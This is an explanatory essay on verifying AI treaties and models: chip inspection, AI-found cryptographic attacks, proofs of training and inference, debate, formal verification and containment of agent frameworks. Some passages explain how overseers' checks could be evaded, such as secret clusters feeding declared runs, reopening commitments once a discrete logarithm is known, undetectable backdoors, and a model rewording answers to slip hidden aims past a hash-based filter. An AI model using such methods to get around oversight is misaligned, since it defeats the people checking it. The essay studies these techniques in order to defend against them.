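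This works much less well for chips sold before the register existed. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Shavit expected them to be slow and expensive for large training runs because they exchange data much more slowly, but noted research on getting around this limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, leaves consumer cards out of its analysis.

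Inspectors would also have to look for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, financial audits, records from companies that supply cooling or power equipment, and visits during construction to check for hidden rooms. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground or under water, but it would then need specialized contractors, whose employees might reveal it.

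The more people involved in a violation, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had, for illustration, a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 30 carefully chosen people, it would be only 26%. A violator would therefore keep the group small, and the safeguard of having people who might report becomes weaker as AI systems take over more of the research.

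Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But a state may not want to reveal how it obtained its evidence, which makes it harder to convince others.

Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the verifier regularly renews a licence. A hidden data centre would then soon become useless. However, whoever issues the licences could switch off a rival's computers, so states may refuse such chips unless several parties must approve every shutdown.

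Violators can also combine hidden and declared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes violators who do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large declared run. The record of the large run could be genuine, so inspectors would have to recognize the forbidden method in it.

### How far companies and governments have gone

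In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

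The letter contains no plan for verification, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that a collective slowdown would require a way to verify that everyone complied. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want the US to speed up work on verification so that a slowdown is an option.

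Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and have continuing access to training. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* compares this with China's rules, under which regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of public AI services but outside evaluators have no permanent role. Such access could help confirm declared training runs, but it wouldn't reveal a secret data centre elsewhere.

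Governments have moved more slowly. At a summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But President Trump said afterwards that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up its technology to China, as AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was still not working in mid-November, although the two governments planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI.

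Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always be involved in decisions about major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these announcements provides for inspecting chips or training records. Meanwhile, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US is tightening its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

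Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so the government may not have the information that the new safety channel is supposed to carry.

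## When AI weakens the assumptions behind the cryptography

The hashes of a training record, the signing keys in a chip and any zero-knowledge proofs that rivals exchange are secure only while the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems. An AI developer that proves something about its own model may have used an unreleased model to find attacks nobody has published. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, its system for proving a model's outputs, and published an attack that one of its models had found on part of the mathematics behind new encryption standards.

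### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns logical formulas made of clauses with at most three variables each. Checking whether such a formula can be satisfied by trying every assignment of true and false to its n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(εn) steps on the hardest formulas, for some constant ε above zero, so the running time still grows exponentially with n.

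In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that refute this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as

2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant c. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would save nothing at 65,536 variables. The exponent would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, far more than there are atoms in the Earth.

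OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organizing an independent review, which was still open in early December, and have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. The machine-checked proof and a second, independent algorithm make a mistake unlikely. Brunner and colleagues already treat the hypothesis as false.

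One proposal is to return to an older hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict. It rules out, for example, any algorithm whose running-time exponent grows only as n^0.99. Many results that relied on the stronger hypothesis still hold under the older one, with slightly smaller exponents.

The direct effect on cryptography is small. An attacker could write "find two files with the same 256-bit hash" as a formula and run the new algorithm on it. If the formula has 65,536 variables and c = 1, the search would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, whereas hashing random files finds such a pair after about 2¹²⁸ hashes. The algorithms matter more as a starting point for specialized attacks.

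### Elliptic curves and lattices

One such attack concerns elliptic curves, which are sets of points that can be added together. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x given a point G and a multiple xG. The best general methods take about 2¹²⁸ operations to solve it for P-256, a curve commonly used on the web.

Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a preprint by Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum, who build on the October algorithms. For a curve over a b-bit prime field, they claim an expected running time of

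2^(c · b / (log b)^(1/4)).

With c = 1 and b = 256, this is about 2¹⁵², slower than the existing methods. The true constant may be larger or smaller. The preprint doesn't estimate the computation needed to break P-256, it hasn't been peer reviewed, and nobody has publicly recovered a key using its method. Guan and colleagues stress that the result depends on the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis being correct.

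A large quantum computer would break elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments and companies are replacing it, mostly with schemes based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography more efficient. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both rely on structured lattices.

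The algorithm beats earlier methods only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as "still dramatically slower than the methods that already exist" for real keys. The company tried to extend the attack to deployed systems and failed. It now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, but the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones.

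The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion. Its members include Justin Thaler and Yael Tauman Kalai, who have written some of the main works on the proofs discussed here. The number of quantum operations the new method would need to break today's standards has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). However, the group expects researchers to improve the attack.

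An earlier result shows that AI can also reduce security at realistic sizes. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for standardization. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The estimated work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the middle one and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the largest. The two larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

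### Warnings without details

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that supported the move.

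Google then announced that from mid-March its browser would warn users about websites whose certificates rely on P-256. Mozilla is also moving away from the curve but has set no date. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who saw no sign that either company believes a practical break exists today.

The government hasn't identified the discoveries behind its warning. thezvi attributes the warning to unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. No public evidence supports the rumour that AI has broken RSA-2048. OpenAI's Mark Chen denied another rumour, that someone had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can.

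Unpublished attacks are a greater problem than published ones for someone checking a proof, because nobody can choose key sizes to withstand an attack they don't know about. The review group therefore asked AI companies to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted them and how much effort they had put in.

### Which proofs depend on what

Freivalds' check and the interactive sum-check protocol on a public computation remain sound even if cryptographic assumptions fail, because their error bounds hold against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier only needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, so it should get them from a physical source rather than a program whose output the prover might guess.

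A non-interactive version of sum-check loses this protection, because a hash replaces the verifier's random draws. In the earlier example of a false total of 13, the prover's first polynomial agreed with the honest one only at X₁ = 0. A prover that could make the hash output 0 would get the false total accepted.

To prove something about secret weights, a developer must commit to them, and a short commitment can never bind a developer with unlimited computing power. Many different models share each 256-bit fingerprint, and the developer is bound only because it can't find a second model that has the same fingerprint. A much longer commitment could match just one set of weights, but then someone with unlimited computing power could find the weights by trying every possibility. A proof about secret weights therefore needs an unproven assumption for either its soundness or its secrecy.

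Many proof systems, including zkLLM, use elliptic curves for their commitments. In the simplest version, the developer commits to a number w by picking a random r and publishing

C = wG + rH,

where G and H are public points on the curve. Nobody is supposed to know the x for which H = xG. A developer who finds x can open C as any other number w′ by claiming that the random number was

r′ = r + (w − w′)/x.

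For example, let x = 5, w = 3 and r = 4. Then C is 23 times G, because 3 + 4 × 5 = 23. The developer can later claim that w was 8 and r was 3, because 8 + 3 × 5 is also 23. Once the developer knows the discrete logarithm x, they can do the same for every commitment that uses these two points.

| Basis of the proof | What the prover must be unable to do | Effect of a large quantum computer | Effect of the 2026 results |
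|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Find a discrete logarithm | Breaks them | A faster method in theory, with no known cost at real sizes |
| Structured lattices | Find unusually short vectors in a lattice | No practical attack known | A faster quantum method, but only at enormous sizes |
| Unstructured lattices | Find unusually short vectors in a lattice | No practical attack known | More confidence than before |
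| Hash functions | Find collisions or steer the output | Weakens them somewhat | None of these results attacks them |
| Interactive sum-check on a public computation | Predict the verifier's random draws | None | None |

### When a break comes later

Suppose an auditor accepts a proof in 2026 and someone breaks the underlying cryptography in 2030. Provers can then forge new proofs, but the auditor's check remains valid if the prover couldn't have forged the proof in 2026. A person who first sees the proof in 2030 needs reliable evidence of when it was made, because it could be a recent forgery.

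The auditor also has to consider whether the prover already knew about the attack in 2026. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, a month before publishing it, but a developer that wanted to forge proofs would have kept the attack secret.

Commitments that a developer opens later are more vulnerable. Under Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips, a developer hashes its training records and reveals parts of them only when inspectors ask. If the hash function becomes insecure before then, the developer could present a different record that matches the original hash. The developer should therefore commit to the same records again with a stronger hash function while the old one is still secure, and prove that both commitments are to the same data.

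Chips are harder to update than files. The NSA warns that the parts of a device that verify its software may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An owner who can compute discrete logarithms could recover a chip's elliptic-curve signing key without opening the chip.

Secrecy can't be restored once it is broken. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. Someone could record proofs in the same way. If the prover in the map-colouring proof commits to the colours by encrypting them, anyone who saved the messages and later breaks the encryption can read the whole colouring, even if the proof was sound and the prover was honest.

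A recorded proof can't reveal more information than it contains. FlashProve's proofs are 18.8 megabytes each, while the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight. If the weights can't be compressed, an attacker would need about 21,000 proofs to recover them all, even if the proofs' secrecy failed completely, but a busy provider could publish that many.

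The simple elliptic-curve commitment doesn't have this weakness. For every w′ there is an r′ that gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about w even to someone who can compute discrete logarithms. Secrecy has to last as long as the weights are valuable, while soundness only has to hold when someone checks the proof or opens the commitment. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret for decades should therefore prefer proofs with this kind of secrecy, even though their soundness is then only computational.

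### Rewinding or longer hashes

Guan and colleagues cite the 2026 results to argue for their rewindable proofs. The succinct proofs in practical use rest on assumptions that range from standard ones about hash functions to riskier ones that make proofs faster. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is prudent to rely on these proofs to oversee AI systems when AI is also testing the assumptions. A rewindable proof needs no cryptographic commitment, so progress in codebreaking doesn't weaken it.

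Rewinding can also save the prover work. To commit with a hash, the prover has to compute the entire encoded record of its computation, because the hash covers all of it. A rewindable prover can wait for the verifier's requests and compute only the parts of the encoding it asks for.

Hash-based proofs with larger parameters may be safe enough. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake made a similar argument about signatures, saying that Anthropic's lattice papers vindicated the decision to plan only for hash-based schemes in Bitcoin and Ethereum. Finding a collision in a 512-bit hash by brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps. The attack on HAWK reduced the exponent in the number of steps by 28 to 41%. Hash functions work very differently, but even if an attack on a 512-bit hash reduced the exponent by 41%, finding a collision would still take about 2¹⁵¹ steps. Larger parameters make proofs longer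 and give the prover more work.

Larger parameters don't help if someone finds a fundamental flaw that makes collisions easy at any size. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing two fingerprints from unrelated hash functions. To cheat, the developer would then need two files that collide under both functions. This follows the review group's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

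The better choice depends on who is checking the model. A developer checking its own model can rewind it and avoid the assumptions. An outside auditor usually can't do this with secret weights, because anyone who can save and restore the whole model can also copy it. Trusted hardware could hide the weights from the auditor, but the auditor would then depend on the hardware's signing keys, which rely on cryptography too. For outside audits of secret weights, hash-based proofs with generous parameters currently look safer.

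## What the proofs certify and what they leave out

A proof certifies only the statement it proves, however strong the cryptography is. The table below compares what the main protocols certify, grouping them by whether the statement is about an answer, a computation or a measured property.

| Object | Method | Statement certified | Who or what people must trust | Soundness | Cost | Largest demonstration |
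|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Debate | The judge would reach this answer under best play | The judge and one honest, skilled debater | Statistical, given perfect play | The judge checks one path, but the honest side may need exponential time | 507 human judgments in one study |
| Answer | Doubly-efficient debate | A full human review would approve the answer | The reviewers and one honest debater | Statistical | Slightly more than the full review for each debater, one question for the judge | Theorem |
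| Answer | Prover-estimator debate | Most of a model's answers are right | The judge and a well-trained estimator | On average over many questions | Grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step | Theorem |
| Answer | Random checks of subclaims | This answer is right, if the argument is stable | The judge | Statistical | About 4,700 five-round debates when ρ = 4 | Theorem |
| Answer | Rewinding one model | A robust procedure gives this output | Whoever answers the questions, and a sealed environment | Statistical | About 60 times direct computation for the prover | 67 million questions to a digit classifier |
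| Answer | Prover-verifier game | A trained network finds the argument convincing | The trained network | Tested, not proved | Half the gain in accuracy | GPT-4-family models on school mathematics |
| Answer | Proof in Lean | A formal statement follows from the axioms | The kernel, and whoever reads the statement | No error if the kernel and logic are sound | Proofs can be very hard to find but are quick to check | A library of 266,437 theorems |
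| Computation | Proof of an output | y = f(θ, x) | The proof software | Computational | 41 to 94 times running the model | 400 billion parameters |
| Computation | Proof of training | θ = Train(D, θ₀, s) | The proof software | Computational | 137 times ordinary fine-tuning | One fine-tuning step with 13 billion parameters |
| Computation | Chip logs and replays | Declared training followed the rules | Chip firmware, inspectors and a shared data centre | Tested, not proved | A few per cent of the training run | Language models with up to a billion parameters |
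| Measured property | Proof of an audit score | v = L(f_θ(S)) | The proof software and the auditor's choice of test | Computational | 131 seconds per sequence | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |
| Measured property | Proof of a near-best error rate | error(h) ≤ best error in H + ε | The buyer's own sample | Statistical | About √d examples instead of d | Theorem for simple models |

A certificate from debate or rewinding can't be better than the human judgments it relies on, and a proof in Lean depends on someone writing the right statement to prove. Proofs about a computation avoid both problems because the claim they prove, y = f(θ, x), is exact whatever the model is for. This helps explain why such proofs already work for models with 400 billion parameters, while several debate protocols exist only as theorems.

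### Three proofs about one model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a public model to answer questions about medicines and keeps the new weights secret. It publishes a single commitment C to the weights and supplies three proofs:

1. **Training.** The declared program, run on dataset D from the public starting weights θ₀ with seed s, produced the weights in C.
2. **Audit.** The weights in C have a score of v on 3,000 test prompts S, which an auditor revealed only after the developer had published C.
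3. **Inference.** Given a hospital's question x, the weights in C produce the reply y.

Each proof alone shows only that the developer knows some weights that match C. Since the developer can't find two sets of weights with the same commitment, all three proofs must concern the same θ. Together they establish that

θ = Train(D, θ₀, s), L(f_θ(S)) = v and y = f_θ(x).

The hospital can now trace its reply to the model the auditor tested, and from there to a declared training run and dataset. If the auditor drew the 3,000 prompts at random from real use and found no failures, the failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%.

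Building this chain would require additional proofs. Training needs finer rounding than running a model does, so the developer would have to prove that rounding the trained weights gives the weights used in the other two proofs. If the proof systems use different kinds of commitment, the developer would also have to prove that these commitments hold the same weights.

Even then, the chain doesn't establish that

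for every question x, the reply f_θ(x) is harmless.

The dataset, starting weights and seed determine θ, and θ determines the reply to every possible question. In one sense, then, the proofs already settle whether the model is harmless. But nobody knows what all those replies are, and none of the proofs defines "harmless".

### Safe on every input

An auditor with the weights could confirm a model's score on 3,000 prompts by running it on each one. No number of successful runs can confirm that the model is safe on every input, although one failure can refute it. Logicians call this kind of claim, that every case passes a test a computer can carry out, a Π₁ statement.

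*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses this definition to show that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, and that some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given formal theory. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every individual output that complies with a policy if outputs can be arbitrarily complex.

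These results concern all programs or all cases, so they don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. They also don't directly apply to a model that accepts only prompts of limited length, since a computer could in principle try every prompt. But trying them all is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

Researchers who verify neural networks therefore reason about whole ranges of inputs at once. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with two ReLUs that computes

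y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive, only the first ReLU is active and y = x. If x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. If x is zero, y is zero. In all three cases y is at most 1, and together they cover the infinitely many inputs in the range.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. All known exact methods therefore take exponential time in the worst case, although they can often rule out most combinations early.

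A single bad input proves that a network violates a property, but no known method gives a short written proof for every network that satisfies it. An interactive proof could help in principle, because a prover could use sum-check to show that the number of bad inputs is zero. But with the known general method, the prover's work grows with the number of possible inputs, which makes it infeasible for 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts.

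Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can each be active or inactive, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. This property covers a wide range of situations, and aircraft designers can state it precisely in terms of distance, speed and direction.

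Exact verifiers can now attempt much larger networks, but usually for narrower claims. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on a contest between seven tools, with networks ranging from the same collision-avoidance system to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A tool entered for a network did not necessarily solve every problem, and a typical image-recognition problem is only to determine whether small changes to one given image can change its classification.

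The contest's rules reflect the difference between proving and refuting a property. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. Otherwise, the organizers count its answer as wrong.

A language model with 400 billion parameters is nearly 3,000 times the size of VGG-16. A proof that it never gives dangerous advice would also have to cover every possible prompt, not just small variations on one.

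Looking inside the model doesn't always help either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour. AISI's list of open questions includes when developers can still defend against such behaviour. AISI also wants researchers to develop heuristic arguments, which a machine can check but which may rely on assumptions, for instance that certain quantities are unrelated. Such an argument might estimate the probability of a failure too rare to show up in tests, but it wouldn't rule the failure out.

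### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to avoid verifying large neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using AI to discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code. The AI would also supply a proof that the code meets a specification, and secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. People would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this works even if the AI is untrustworthy, because no system can prove a false theorem and checking a proof takes little compute. One proof checker they mention has 300 lines of code.

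In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework, which Nora Ammann summarizes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A powerful AI system wouldn't act on the world directly. Its outputs would first go through a check with three components: a world model that predicts their effects, a safety specification that defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier. The verifier might prove a statement such as

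according to world model W, this action leads to an unacceptable state with probability at most 1%.

The proof can be valid even if W is wrong or the specification is incomplete. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that this makes strong guarantees about the physical world unrealistic in the near term. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to verify the landing software, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

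Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Accurate predictions would also need detailed data about the body's initial state.

Even a perfect world model wouldn't define harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule based only on the photograph can't determine whether it is misinformation. One commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule this out, a proof would need a description of every server the program might contact.

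### Replies to the critics

Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. If the model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the guarantee holds whether the actual temperature is 20 or 45. For a virus, she suggests, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

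Cautious models of this kind could make some problems manageable, but they don't remove the need for a good specification. A DNA sequence can cause harm in more than one way, as Dickson points out, so someone still has to decide which ways the specification covers.

In the comments on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes an even simpler specification for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers could try to prove that the machine follows the list, but the board would still have to judge whether everything on it is safe. This seems a sensible way to handle the specification gap, because people can see what is left to judgment and who is responsible for it. Researchers would also have to wait for the board's approval before making new sequences.

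Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs. If observations differ from the world model's predictions, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. The verifier then only has to show that the system can still return to safety after the next few steps, which is easier than proving that it will stay safe indefinitely.

Monitoring can be useful even when developers have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. One commenter, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 proposal, therefore goes too far in objecting that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if developers really had a guarantee. But monitoring helps only if the sensors measure the right things and the cautious controller has time to act.

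The same commenter called the whole programme "vaporware". Another replied that this was unfair to proposals at most a year and a half old, but agreed that no compelling demonstrations existed yet.

The two sides disagree less about which tasks suit the framework. Ammann considers it a good fit for managing power grids or supply chains, but not for making chatbots safe or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Omohundro concedes that directly verifying today's large models is unlikely to be practical, and wants a trusted program to check each proposed action instead.

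Ammann hopes to contain AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A third commenter asks how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology or specify that a system won't exploit it, and this central question remains open.

Part of Ammann's answer is to limit what the AI can communicate. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline. Its choice carries at most one bit of information, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

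Many tasks, however, have more than one acceptable solution. AISI gives research advice as an example and warns that a model could choose among the plausible answers to serve a hidden aim. Accepting only texts whose hash has a certain value wouldn't prevent this, because the model could reword its preferred answer until the hash matched. Proofs of uniqueness therefore help most with tasks that already have precise specifications.

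### Results since 2025

Dickson expected AI to be better at finding proofs than at building world models and specifications. Proof-finding has improved quickly. Ammann reports that the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. But those problems already come with precise statements. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that formally reliable world models "remain challenging to construct".

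A result from May 2026 avoids both the world model and the neural network. AI agents act through ordinary software, called a framework, that turns the model's outputs into actions such as sending a message or deleting a file. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that such a framework complies with a fixed policy no matter what the model does. The statement is roughly:

for every sequence of actions the model could request, every outside effect of the framework complies with the policy.

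The proof covers every possible input to the framework, not to the model. It treats the model as a box that may return any action from a defined list of types. The verifier never examines the weights, so neither the size of the network nor any behaviour hidden in it affects the proof. Induction is enough here because the framework starts in an acceptable state and, whatever action it receives, its next step produces only permitted effects and leaves it in an acceptable state.

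Moon and Varshney carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a minimalist agent framework, in Dafny, a programming language with automated proof checking. They believe it is the first proof of this kind for an agent framework. They used language models to write the specification and the proof, and added checks that reject trivially true specifications, but people still have to review the policy itself.

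The guarantee also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework. The proof doesn't cover actions the agent takes by another route, such as a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

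*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* sets a similar condition for relying on a safety proof, which is that the formal description must match the system developers deploy. The verifier must also be sound and the underlying theory consistent. Like safety, soundness and consistency are claims about infinitely many cases, so tests can't establish them.

Containment works best against harms that people can define as forbidden actions. In the medicines example, a verified framework could prevent the model from sending patient records to an unapproved address. It couldn't prevent the model from recommending the wrong dose, because the policy has to allow the model to send advice to the hospital. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee.
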